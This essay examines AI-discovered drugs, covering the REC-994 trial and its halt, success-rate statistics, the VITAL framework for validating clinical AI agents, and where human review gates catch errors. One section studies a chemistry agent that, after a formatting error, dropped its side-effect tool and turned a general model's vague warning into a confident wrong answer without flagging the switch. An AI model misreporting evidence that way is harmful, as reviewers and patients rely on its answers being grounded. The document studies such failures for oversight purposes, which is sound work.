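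Recursion (2025) reported that REC-994 met the safety goal. Side effects were about as common as with the placebo, and the researchers attributed no serious ones to the drug. The MRI results were less clear:

| Group | Patients in the analysis | Patients whose total lesion volume fell | Average change in volume | p-value against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mg | 20 | 50% | −457 mm³ | 0.449 |
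| 200 mg | 17 | Similar to placebo | +61 mm³ | 0.987 |
| Placebo | 18 | 28% | +53 mm³ | |

The p-value of 0.449 means that if the drug did nothing, a difference at least this large would still appear about 45% of the time. The average could also depend on very few people. A single patient whose lesions shrank by about 9,100 mm³ could produce an average of −457 mm³ in a group of 20.

The percentages reflect improvement in only 10 of 20 patients on the higher dose, 400 milligrams, and 5 of 18 on placebo. If those 15 patients would have improved regardless of treatment, chance would put at least 10 of them in the 400-milligram group about 14% of the time.

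Recursion also highlighted a trend on the modified Rankin scale, a clinician's rating of how disabled a patient is. But the 400-milligram group started with more disability than the placebo group, so it had more room to improve. The groups did not differ on six other measures of symptoms and daily functioning. With seven measures, it would not be surprising if one favoured the drug by chance.

Recursion's first announcement, in September 2024, had reported no improvement in outcomes rated by patients or physicians, according to BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy*. But Najat Khan, who led the company's research and development, called the findings encouraging and said they would help it design its next study, which might use higher doses and more patients. Recursion was then leaning towards continuing and planned to meet the FDA.

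### What changed the decision

Most of the new evidence came from an extension of the same trial. Of the patients who completed the first 12 months, 80% stayed on, and those who had been taking the placebo or the lower dose switched to 400 milligrams.

If the drug shrank lesions, the patients who switched from placebo to the drug should have begun to improve. According to Recursion (2025), they showed no promising trend on MRI or in their ability to function. Patients who had taken 400 milligrams from the start did not continue their earlier trend, and the company could not distinguish their results from the natural course of the disease.

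The switch from placebo was the most useful part of the extension because it repeated the experiment in people who had not contributed to the original trend, which more analysis of the first 12 months could not have done. But nobody in the extension was still taking a placebo, so the company had to compare the patients with what usually happens in CCM, and people who join and stay in a trial may not be typical. The company's announcement gave no figures for the extension, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the result was.

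Recursion dropped REC-994 in May 2025 during a review of all its drugs. It had merged with Exscientia, another AI drug company, six months earlier and had just lost $203 million in one quarter. In the review, Recursion ended three clinical programmes or offered them to partners, so money was clearly a consideration. The results alone were a good reason not to fund a larger trial of the same dose, but a company with fewer alternatives might have tried the higher doses Khan had mentioned.

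The same review stopped REC-2282, a drug for a type of brain tumour. For that drug, the announcement cites a futility threshold, the minimum result for a trial to be worth continuing. One dose passed it, but the higher dose and the combined results did not. For REC-994, the announcement cites only the "totality of data". A threshold set before the extension would have made it easier to tell how much the decision depended on the drug and how much on the budget.

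Gibson had reasons to keep developing REC-994. He traces the drug back to his time as a graduate student, and CCM was the first disease Recursion explored with AI. Stopping was probably easier because Recursion had other drugs in trials, unlike the single-drug companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study.

| When | Decision | Who made it | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Phase 1 | Develop tempol for CCM | Recursion | Cells and mice |
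| 2020–2022 | Test it in patients | Recursion, with regulators and ethics committees able to refuse | Safety in healthy volunteers |
| September 2024 | Plan for another trial | Recursion | A year of safety data and a trend on MRI |
| May 2025 | Stop | Recursion | No lasting benefit in the extension |
| May 2026 | Resume research | A patient group | None from patients |

The last row concerns a charity, the Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation. In *REC-994 Assets Transferred*, it announced that it had licensed the drug and the trial results from Recursion and now owned the stored samples and the remaining supply. It wants to find out which patients responded and why.

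That will be difficult because lesions also shrank in 28% of the placebo group. At that rate, five or six of the 20 patients on the higher dose would have had their lesions shrink without the drug, so about half of the ten apparent responders may not have responded to it. Any marker the researchers find will need testing in new patients.

### 21 of 24, then 4 of 10

The best-known figures on AI-discovered drugs as a group come from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They examined the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. By the end of 2023, 24 had completed Phase 1, and 21 of those (88%) counted as successes. Ten had completed Phase 2, and four of those counted as successes.

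According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, their broad definition covered small molecules, biological drugs and vaccines discovered with AI, existing drugs AI matched to a new disease, and compounds aimed at targets AI found. REC-994 fits this definition, and its move into Phase 2 would count as a Phase 1 success.

The analysis came from Boston Consulting Group, which also published its own article about the findings. The firm advises drug companies and benefits if they want help with AI. That interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and a purely promotional analysis probably wouldn't have emphasised a Phase 2 rate no better than average.

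The samples are small, so the true Phase 1 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, and the Phase 2 rate from 12% to 74%. Whether the Phase 1 result is unusual also depends on the comparison. Reviews of the study give a historical rate of 40% to 65%, which is below the plausible range. But AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the FDA's rough figure as 70%, which is within it.

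A more recent count, presented at a 2026 cancer conference, included 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. These figures are not success rates, because many of the drugs are still in trials and a drug can complete a phase without succeeding in it. The newer count also has fewer drugs through Phase 2 than Jayatunga and colleagues found more than two years earlier, so the two counts must have used different criteria and can't be combined to show a trend.

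Results since then have been mixed. Rentosertib entered Phase 3 in September 2026, joining an AI-engineered asthma antibody from Generate:Biomedicines. Recursion now has early results for REC-4881, a drug for an inherited disease that causes many bowel polyps. In the first six patients assessed, the typical reduction in polyps was 43%, although one patient got substantially worse. Recursion (2026) calls the Phase 2 signals strong, and the company has begun talking to the FDA about what approval would require. However, the trial has no placebo group, and REC-994's early trend also looked promising before the drug was dropped.

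Other drug candidates have failed on efficacy or safety. BenevolentAI's eczema cream BEN-2293 met its safety goal in a trial of 91 adults but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough. In August 2025, Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics-based software, stopped developing a cancer drug after two patients in Phase 1 died of causes related to the treatment.

The research paper *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) distinguishes finding a molecule that binds to a target from finding a drug, which needs many other properties. It calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited", as Primack and Rychlewski report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026). In an essay for Timmerman Report, the same researchers argue that AI predicted protein shapes so well because the data were unusually suited to the task. The data on whether a drug will help a patient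 are much poorer.

### Zasocitinib and the label

As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). AIAIAI.FYI repeats the claim but cites IntuitionLabs, so it isn't independent confirmation. The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so the claim can't be checked against an official list.

The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. In two Phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review, and a decision is due in the first quarter of 2027.

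If the FDA approves Nimbus's psoriasis compound, some people will call it the first AI-discovered drug. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulation, which calculates how molecules should interact instead of learning this from examples. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and its head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call it the "first AI-approved drug". The compound's target, the protein TYK2, was also familiar. In 2022, the FDA approved another psoriasis drug that acts on it.

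IntuitionLabs seems to take the narrower view, since it names rentosertib as the most advanced AI-discovered drug even though zasocitinib is further along.

The claim might already be false under a broader definition. In early 2020, BenevolentAI used its software to suggest that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might help people with COVID-19. The FDA approved it for that use in 2022. Software designed neither baricitinib nor tempol (REC-994), so anyone who counts REC-994 as a failure for AI needs a reason not to count baricitinib as a success.

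Charlotte Deane, an Oxford professor, has pointed out that "AI-discovered" has no agreed definition and that people were heavily involved in every example so far, according to an article reposted by Human Progress. A more informative label would state whether software found the drug's target, designed the molecule, chose it from a list or matched it to a disease, so that a Phase 2 failure would count against the right part of the process. REC-994 was a known compound matched to a disease, so its failure is evidence against that match and provides almost no evidence about software that designs molecules.

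### What a high Phase 1 rate can't separate

If the high Phase 1 rate is real, AI may be good at designing molecules that the body absorbs well and tolerates, as Jayatunga and colleagues suggest. That would be valuable even if the Phase 2 success rate stayed the same. If 88% of drugs passed Phase 1 instead of 50%, and 40% of those passed Phase 2, 35 of every 100 would get through both phases instead of 20.

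But familiar targets and lower-risk chemistry could also raise the rate. If earlier drugs have acted on a protein without serious harm, a new drug that acts on it is more likely to be safe, whoever designed it. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the view of Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes combine established biology with lower-risk chemistry. REC-994 was a known compound, so its safety in Phase 1 was not evidence that software can design safe molecules.

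The Phase 1 success rate also depends on which candidates people allow into trials. Imagine two companies that each consider 100 candidates. At the first, the software is excellent, and 87.5% of its candidates would pass Phase 1. The committee sends all 100 to trials. At the second, only 40 would pass, but a strict committee advances 35 of those 40 and only 5 of the other 60. Of the 40 drugs that enter trials, 35 pass, which is also 87.5%.

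The two companies would publish identical success rates, even though the first has better software and the second has a better committee. Without its committee, 60 of the second company's next 100 candidates would fail in human trials, so an investor would be making an expensive mistake to conclude from its record that the committee was an unnecessary delay.

Business decisions further complicate the count, as they do for forecasting software like inClinico. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that the developers of Exscientia's DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, dropped it after Phase 1 despite a favourable safety profile.

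### The missing record of rejections

To judge the software and the people separately, outsiders would need to know what happened to the candidates that never reached a trial. For each programme, a company could record:

- how many molecules the software proposed and how it ranked them
- which ones chemists removed, altered or could not make
- which ones the nomination committee rejected, and what evidence it had at the time
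- whether each rejection was about safety, effectiveness, manufacturing or money.

The company should write down its reasons when it drops a drug, because later accounts can differ. Exscientia stopped a cancer drug in 2023, saying it would be hard to find a dose that was both effective and safe enough. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the decision to a competitor's disappointing data. Both reasons may be true, but they have different implications for Exscientia's molecule.

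Even a complete record would not show whether the rejections were right. Nobody should give people a drug that a committee considers unsafe just to test the committee's judgement. But as with the Virtual Lab's rejected suggestions, a laboratory could test a random sample of the rejected molecules. If those molecules proved as safe as the ones the company advanced, the people choosing between them probably did little to improve safety.

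Other researchers' work can sometimes show whether a rejected compound would have been effective. REC-994 was one of two compounds left from a list of 2,100, and other groups have been testing rapamycin and atorvastatin against CCM. If either drug was on that list and works in patients, the record of the original screen would show whether the software rejected it based on the images or a later experiment ruled it out.

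## VITAL: testing whether human review catches errors

A company's list of rejected candidates shows what its reviewers turned down, but finding out what they missed requires testing them. VITAL, the framework behind the three conditions for effective oversight (knowledge, authority and time), treats human review as another part of an AI workflow that can fail, so a company should test it along with the software.

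VITAL stands for Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence. Burugupalli and colleagues work mainly for AstraZeneca, the trial-services company IQVIA and the chip maker NVIDIA, and one is at the University of California, Irvine.

### What the framework rests on

The team reviewed 113 sources, of which 72 were peer-reviewed papers and the rest were regulatory documents, preprints and industry material. Ninety touched on human interaction and governance. The validation problem that matters most for sign-off, the limits of an agent's autonomy and its approval gates, received the least coverage. Only five sources raised it, compared with 98 that raised changes in a model's behaviour over time.

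The 18 interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes each and took place between January and March 2026. The experts worked in areas such as clinical operations, data science, security and governance. The roles listed do not include ethics committee members or trial participants. Interviews like these are a good way to learn how things go wrong, but they can't measure how often that happens.

In one example, an agent ranks hospitals for a trial. One component reads the protocol correctly and another correctly retrieves each hospital's past enrolment. But the information passed between them leaves out how busy the hospitals are now, so the ranking is misleading.

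VITAL has four layers, which a hypothetical agent can illustrate. The agent compares a company's candidates and recommends which one should enter Phase 1, a job similar to that of Sanofi's adviser.

1. **Context and risk.** The company writes down who will use the agent, what data it may read, which decision it influences and what it must never do. This agent may rank candidates but may not contact a clinic.
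2. **Controls.** The company puts eight kinds of control in place, including data checks, activity logs and limits on the agent's tools. For example, the agent can read the toxicology database but not edit it.
3. **Behaviour.** Testers examine how the agent plans, uses tools, retrieves evidence, coordinates with other agents and works with people. They might run the same comparison ten times, or remove a study to see whether the agent reports the gap.
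4. **Documentation.** The company keeps ten categories of evidence and specifies which changes, such as a new model version, require fresh tests.

Burugupalli and colleagues also propose a short record of the final decision. It would list the few claims the approval depends on, the evidence that influenced the decision, and any failed tests or disagreements among experts. They designed it for approving an AI system, but a nomination committee could use it for a drug. Recursion's "totality of data" explanation for dropping REC-994 would have been more informative in that form.

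### Scoring the risk before counting the reviewer

Under VITAL, a company scores an AI agent's risk before counting human review as a control, and it must show that the review is effective. Otherwise, a company might call its candidate-ranking agent low-risk because a committee checks every recommendation. It would then test the agent lightly and probably not test the committee at all, even though the low rating depended on the committee catching mistakes.

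The score is:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

A is the base risk, which rises with the agent's autonomy. The other three factors are multipliers:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| A, base risk | 1–3 for finding or summarising information, 4 for applying fixed rules, 5–6 for recommending, 7 for carrying out approved actions, 8–10 for pursuing goals, trading them off or changing its own rules |
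| Reversibility | 1 if people can easily undo the result, 1.25 if they partly can, 1.5 if it is difficult |
| Transparency | 1 if people can follow how the agent got its result, 1.25 if they partly can, 1.5 if the result is hard to explain or contest |
| Patient impact | 1 for none, 1.25 for indirect, 1.5 if it affects who can join a trial, 3 for direct care or a safety-critical action |

A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to just under 10 is moderate, 10 to just under 20 is high, 20 to just under 35 is very high, and 35 or more is critical.

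The first worked example is an AstraZeneca system that studies how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. It plans the analysis and carries it out in several steps, so its base risk is 8. People can reject or rerun the analysis, and they can follow how the system did it, so both of those multipliers are 1. The results may indirectly influence which trials the company runs, which gives 1.25 for patient impact:

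8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10

This just reaches the high-risk category.

The Phase 1 agent makes recommendations based on several kinds of evidence, so its base risk is 6. The company can change its mind until the first dose but can't undo a dose, which suggests 1.25 for reversibility. If the same system also produced much of the evidence, the committee will struggle to contest its ranking, so transparency is 1.5. Patient impact is harder to score. The agent never treats anyone, which argues for 1.25, but its advice influences which untested drug a person swallows. On the more cautious reading, patient impact is 3:

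6 × 1.25 × 1.5 × 3 = 33.75

The agent is then very high risk. If the value for patient impact were 1.25, the score would be about 14, which is only high risk. Two careful assessors could therefore differ by a whole category because of one judgement.

VITAL also sets minimum risk categories based on patient impact, so that a tool that could endanger patients isn't rated low just because its base risk is low. If patient impact is 1.5, the category must be at least high. If patient impact is 3, the category must be at least very high, or critical if the base risk is 7 or more. For example, a simple tool that looks up a trial participant's next dose could score 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, which would normally be low risk. But a wrong dose could kill someone, so the minimum raises the category to very high.

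The method's initial score still partly depends on human review. An agent that recommends gets a lower base risk than one that acts, partly because a person makes the decision. AstraZeneca's disease-analysis system also scores 1 for reversibility because people can review and reject its output. That review provides very little protection if they approve everything.

Burugupalli and colleagues partly address this by basing autonomy on what the agent could do if its controls failed. For example, if the Phase 1 agent had a password that let it order a batch of the drug for a clinic, a company should score it as an agent that acts, which would raise its base risk to 7 and its category to critical.

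The multipliers are illustrative. The team chose them to spread the examples across the categories and did not derive them from data on past failures, so a score of 30 does not mean three times the danger of a score of 10. They also tried a narrower set of multipliers, which moved three of their four applications down a category:

| Application | Original score | Score with narrower multipliers |
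|---|---|---|
| Disease and treatment analysis | 10.0, high | 8.8, moderate |
| Choosing trial sites | 6.9, moderate | 6.1, moderate |
| Forecasting enrolment and suggesting remedies | 11.7, high | 8.0, moderate |
| Comparing trial designs | 30.4, very high | 17.6, high |

Companies can set their own multipliers and thresholds, which makes sense for a method this new. But a company in a hurry could choose values that require less testing, so an outside reviewer should ask when the company chose them.

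The first two applications in the table describe real AstraZeneca systems, and the other two are illustrations. All four show how to classify an agent and decide what tests it needs, but none measures whether human reviewers caught more errors or whether the resulting decisions or trials were better.

### How one wrong answer became the next step's evidence

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, PharmaVoice, September 2026) opens with a chemistry agent that was asked whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect, meaning one that affects the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts. This appears to be a case that Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) documented in detail in *ChemToolAgent*. Their agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

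The question gave the molecule's structure in SMILES, a standard text notation. The agent sent the structure to a tool for predicting side effects but typed the label "SMILES:" in front of it, and the tool rejected the input as invalid. The agent then sent the structure, again with the label, to a second tool that converts such text into a standard form, and that tool rejected it too.

The structure was valid and describes timolol and brinzolamide, two glaucoma drugs that doctors can prescribe together in one eye drop. The agent only had to delete the label. Instead, it queried a general language model about a compound with "isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". Brinzolamide contains sulfonamide groups, but neither drug contains an isothiazolone. The model's response was that such compounds could be toxic and that the liver should be monitored. The agent took this as evidence and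 answered yes, but the correct answer in the dataset was no.

The agent made a formatting mistake, misdescribed the molecule and turned a vague warning into a definite answer. Only the formatting mistake triggered an error message. The final answer would not have surprised a reviewer, because many drugs can affect the liver.

The switch to a general model also made the evidence less reliable. On 50 side-effect questions of this kind, the agent with its tools was right 70% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 44%, which is no better than guessing. A reviewer who saw only "yes" could not tell which source the answer came from. Correct formatting would have helped, but the specialised tool might still have been wrong.

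This was apparently the only formatting error among the agent's 102 errors on that dataset, since a chemistry expert attributed more than 99% of them to inaccurate tools. The case illustrates how a mistake can spread, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

A company needs to define recovery carefully. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that an agent retry with corrected inputs, switch tools when appropriate or ask a person for help. This agent switched tools and produced an answer, so a careless company might log a successful recovery. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), a study of drug-discovery agents, counts a recovery only if the original operation eventually succeeds, which it never did here. A sensible gate would require a person's approval whenever an agent abandons a safety tool for a different source.

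In a real discovery programme, the false alarm might have led the company to drop a harmless compound without ever learning of the mistake.

### Ten steps at 95 per cent

Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a ten-stage system that uses language models to find medical studies, combine their results and write a review. They give a simple calculation of how errors could add up. If each stage is right 95% of the time and the stages are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

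0.95 × 0.95 × … (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So about 40% of runs would contain at least one error, even though each stage looks reliable.

Lin and Yeh caution that this substantially overstates the problem. People correct some errors at the system's five human decision points. Some errors don't spread. For example, the system may wrongly leave out one study but handle the others correctly. And some stages use ordinary statistical software, which doesn't invent facts as a language model can.

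Errors may also cluster. Suppose every stage gets unusual molecules wrong and ordinary ones right. If 5% of molecules are unusual, each stage is still right 95% of the time, but 95% of runs are now free of errors instead of 60%, and the other 5% are wrong at every stage. A company with this pattern would do better to look for unusual molecules than to put the same effort into every run.

An error carried over from an earlier step can be hard to see. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) includes a case in which an agent wrongly predicts the product of a chemical reaction and then calculates that product's properties. When the results look odd, the agent repeats the calculations but keeps the wrong molecule. Each calculation could be correct for that molecule, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

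*Mozi* (2026) describes a system of drug-discovery agents with checks between stages. In the paper's example from target selection, an agent picks the wrong version of a protein, one with no role in the disease, and so wastes all the chemistry that follows.

### Where to put the gate

Suppose we add a human reviewer to the same ten steps. A reviewer after step five catches and fixes 80% of the faults from the first five steps. A reviewer at the end catches and fixes 80% of the faults from the last five steps, but only 20% of the earlier ones, because the final report barely shows them. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that reviewers never spoil correct work.

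| Review | Runs with no remaining error |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Middle only | 74% |
| End only | 78% |
| Middle and end | 92% |

A single review midway leaves the later steps unchecked, while a single review at the end misses most early faults. If better records made early faults as easy to see in the report as late ones, a single review at the end would leave about 91% of runs free of errors, almost as many as two reviews would.

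Some faults are visible only in those records. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, describes a type of error in which an agent refers to an earlier event that never happened. The statement may look reasonable, and a reviewer can catch the error only by checking the history. Yu and colleagues found that an agent answering a chemistry exam question chose an answer its own analysis had contradicted. A reviewer who had read only the analysis might have approved the agent's work.

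For the Phase 1 agent, a toxicologist could check the list of studies before the agent compares the candidates. The committee could then review the ranking, and someone could check the final instructions before they reach a clinic. In AstraZeneca's disease-analysis system, people similarly approve the research question, the definition of the patient group, the analysis plan and the final report.

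More gates aren't always better. A toxicologist with 200 approvals a day will probably skim them, and reviewers can overrule an agent that was right. Lin and Yeh note that another system for reviewing medical studies may outperform people at some tasks. They consider it an open question whether human oversight makes their own system more or less accurate, and they have not yet published validation data.

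### What happens when doctors get wrong advice

The 80% catch rate was invented, and real reviewers may do much worse. Experiments on doctors show how faulty AI advice can affect experts.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

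The researchers also showed the clinicians advice from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. This advice lowered accuracy by about 11 points compared with no AI. A randomly chosen group of the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, which should have helped them notice when it relied on the wrong parts. Their accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the small difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance.

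Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of about 7 to 21.

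Because only half of the recommendations contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. But every doctor in this experiment had access to AI advice, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is more informative on this point because it also measured how clinicians did on their own.

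A nomination committee might catch more errors than these doctors because it has several members and days to read the file, and one sceptical toxicologist can change everyone's mind. It might also catch fewer, because it may have only a summary from the same system that made the recommendation, whereas a doctor can check the AI's advice against the X-ray. A committee may also wait years to learn whether a drug works, while doctors often learn within days whether a diagnosis was right. The hospital results are a good reason to test committees, but they don't show what share of errors a committee would catch.

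### Planting errors for reviewers to find

The direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) describes such a test with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors inserted into a research paper, or about 29%, and training made little difference on later papers. No AI was involved, so automation bias can't explain the missed errors.

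A test also needs files without errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error. The design in *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) compares a verified laboratory result with copies that ideally differ from it in only one fact, and it records both misses and false alarms.

Lavinda tried the design on ChatGPT, not on people, using one correct chemistry result and five altered versions. When asked only to evaluate the results, ChatGPT caught three of the five errors. It caught the other two after a follow-up message that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, with no details given. In one of those two cases, it identified the wrong units but did not correct the calculation properly. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct result.

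The pilot is far too small to estimate an error rate, and some of the altered versions differed in more than one way. But it suggests two precautions for tests on people. Reviewers who know that a file may contain a planted error will probably look harder than usual, so the company should mix test files with ordinary work. It should also score noticing an error separately from fixing it. *MolErr2Fix* (2025) similarly separates detecting, locating, explaining and correcting errors when it tests AI models on descriptions of molecules. One such error is confusing a molecule with its mirror image, which can behave differently in the body.

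A company could build such a test around the hypothetical kidney pill. In one file, the summary would list the safety margin for the dogs' livers as ten, while the full tables still showed three. Another file would leave out a study in which human cells reacted badly. Other files would contain no errors. The company would randomly assign reviewers to see either the summary alone or the summary with the agent's full log, then compare how many errors each group found and how many good files it rejected.

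The test would have to be fairly large. If reviewers caught 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If the full log raised the rate from 50% to 80%, each group would need to review about 39 flawed files to give the company an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. This is practical for individual scientists reviewing short files, but not for a committee that meets once a month. Someone outside the committee must also keep a list of the test files and remove them before anyone acts on them.

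Burugupalli and colleagues plan to evaluate VITAL over 12 to 18 months, using three to five AI systems at AstraZeneca, IQVIA and possibly other organisations. They may measure whether different assessors assign the same risk category, how long a validation decision takes, and what share of pre-specified failures is detected in testing. The last measure is the closest to a planted-error test, although it concerns the people validating the AI system rather than the committee that later relies on it. They also suggest changing a system in known ways, such as moving a human gate, to see whether assessors who don't know the expected effect adjust their requirements. None of these measures would show whether the reviewed decisions led to better drugs or safer trials.

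Planted errors also test only for mistakes that someone already knows how to make. In 2006, nobody could have planted the difference between monkey and human T cells in the TGN1412 file, but a test could have included a first dose that was too high for such a strong drug.

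## What the cases share and when an approval adds information

A test with planted errors would directly measure what reviewers add. Without one, we can compare what reviewers in different programmes could see, what they could stop, and what happened next. In the table, we count the reaction of an animal, cell or patient as outside evidence even if the proposer chose the experiment, because the proposer's beliefs can't change the reaction.

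| Case | Who proposed it | Who approved the step | Evidence from outside the proposing system | Who could stop the step | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, first human trials | Insilico's software and staff | Insilico and ethics committees in three countries | Contract laboratories' enzyme and animal tests | Insilico, regulators, ethics committees, investigators | Phase 3 began in September 2026 |
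| B7-H3 cancer drug | Virtual Biotech, for a target people supplied | Nobody | Other companies' B7-H3 drugs | Stanford team | The team left it to drug companies |
| Vorinostat for liver fibrosis | Co-Scientist | Peltz, for laboratory tests | Human liver organoids | Peltz | Less scarring in the organoids |
| Ripasudil for macular degeneration | Robin | FutureHouse researchers, for laboratory tests | Human retinal cells | The researchers | Best result in the cells |
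| Drugs under review at Sanofi | An AI agent recommends whether to advance them | Company committee | Not published | The committee | No published figures on whether decisions improved |
| TGN1412, first dose | TeGenero | MHRA and an ethics committee | Monkey studies | MHRA, ethics committee, clinic, volunteers | Six men in intensive care |
| BIA 10-2474, 50 mg doses | Bial | Bial and Biotrial, under a plan that ANSM and an ethics committee had approved | Animal studies and volunteers' blood samples | Bial, Biotrial, ANSM, ethics committee, volunteers | One man died and four others fell ill |
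| REC-994, further trials | Researchers who screened known compounds with software | Recursion | Patients who switched from placebo to the drug | Recursion | Recursion dropped it |

In every case, someone had the power to stop. The cases differ more in whether the evidence could have exposed a bad drug candidate, which TeGenero's monkey studies could not have done. In Rennes, the volunteers' blood samples gave the companies a reason to stop raising the dose, but they kept to their plan. Recursion's trial extension could expose a drug that didn't work, and the company acted on the result.

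Eight cases can't show which arrangement is best. None of the research agents' proposals reached a patient, so the lack of harm means little.

### When a gate raises the share of good candidates

Suppose that a share p of the candidates reaching a gate are good, meaning that they would prove safe and effective. Reviewers pass good candidates at a rate s and bad ones at a rate f. The share of good candidates after the gate is:

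ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

The top line counts the good candidates that pass, and the bottom line counts all candidates that pass. All numbers in this part and the next are invented unless they come from a named study. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are good, and reviewers pass 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, then 80 good and 360 bad candidates pass. This raises the share of good candidates from 10% to about 18%.

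Now suppose the reviewers know only that the system recommended all 1,000. Whether they approve everything or reject some candidates at random, they pass good and bad ones at the same rate, so s equals f and the share stays at 10%. The system's exact scores might still separate good candidates from bad ones, but the company could use them by setting a stricter cutoff, without a human review.

The formula is simpler in odds. A gate multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by s ÷ f. In the first example, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9. Stricter review therefore doesn't raise the share of good candidates unless it also raises s ÷ f. If a committee passed 8% of the good candidates and 4% of the bad ones, 18% of those it passed would still be good, but it would have 8 good candidates left instead of 80.

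If a second committee is just as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, the odds rise again, to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If it makes the same mistakes, the share stays at 18%. Chemists likewise add little when they review a generator trained on their own ratings. So a drug that has passed a company committee and an ethics committee may have had little more than one review if both relied on the same account of how the drug works.

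### Why the top of a long list disappoints

AI systems can score far more molecules than chemists could make, and companies look only at the highest-scoring ones. This favours molecules that the system has overestimated.

Suppose each molecule's score is its true quality plus a random error. True quality averages 100 points, errors average zero, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The company picks the molecule with the highest score:

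| Molecules scored | Average top score | Average true quality of that molecule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 135 | 118 |
| 10,000 | 154 | 127 |
| 1,000,000 | 169 | 134 |

The chosen molecule gets better as the list grows, so the longer search is worthwhile, but the gap between its score and its quality almost doubles. A molecule reaches the top partly because it is good and partly because the error in its score happened to favour it, and a longer list contains more such errors.

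A rare flaw in the software makes this much worse. Suppose one molecule in 10,000 triggers a flaw that gives it a score of 180 regardless of its quality. A list of 100 molecules will probably contain none of these, but a list of a million will contain about 100, enough to fill the top 100 places. A reviewer who saw only those places would be choosing among molecules whose scores don't reflect their quality.

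Docking, in which software fits virtual molecules into a model of a protein and scores the fit, provides some evidence on this. *Identification of potent high-affinity secondary nucleation inhibitors of Aβ42 aggregation* reports a 54% hit rate from a search of 539 million compounds against a protein that clumps together in Alzheimer's disease, while an earlier search of 1.9 million had found nothing. These results contrast with what the paper describes as a broadly accepted view, that larger searches produce more false hits for difficult targets. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a search of 2.6 billion molecules also gave more potent compounds than a search of 7 million, though the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search.

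Larger searches therefore seem to find better molecules, as predicted in the table, at least when a laboratory tests the top-scoring ones and discards the failures. A committee that sees only the scores doesn't have the laboratory results it would need to identify those failures.

It also has less time for each candidate. Catalogues now list close to 100 billion molecules that a laboratory could buy, and researchers usually look at the top 0.01% or 0.001% of a docking search, according to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*. Even 0.001% of 100 billion is a million molecules. At one minute each, a chemist would need more than eight years of full-time work.

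Suppose a team has 40 hours a month for reviews, and 10% of the candidates are good. If hurried reviewers still recognise most good candidates but miss more of the faults in bad ones, the results might look like this:

| Candidates a month | Minutes for each | Good ones passed | Bad ones passed | Share good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% | 40% | 18% |
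| 2,000 | 1.2 | 80% | 70% | 11% |

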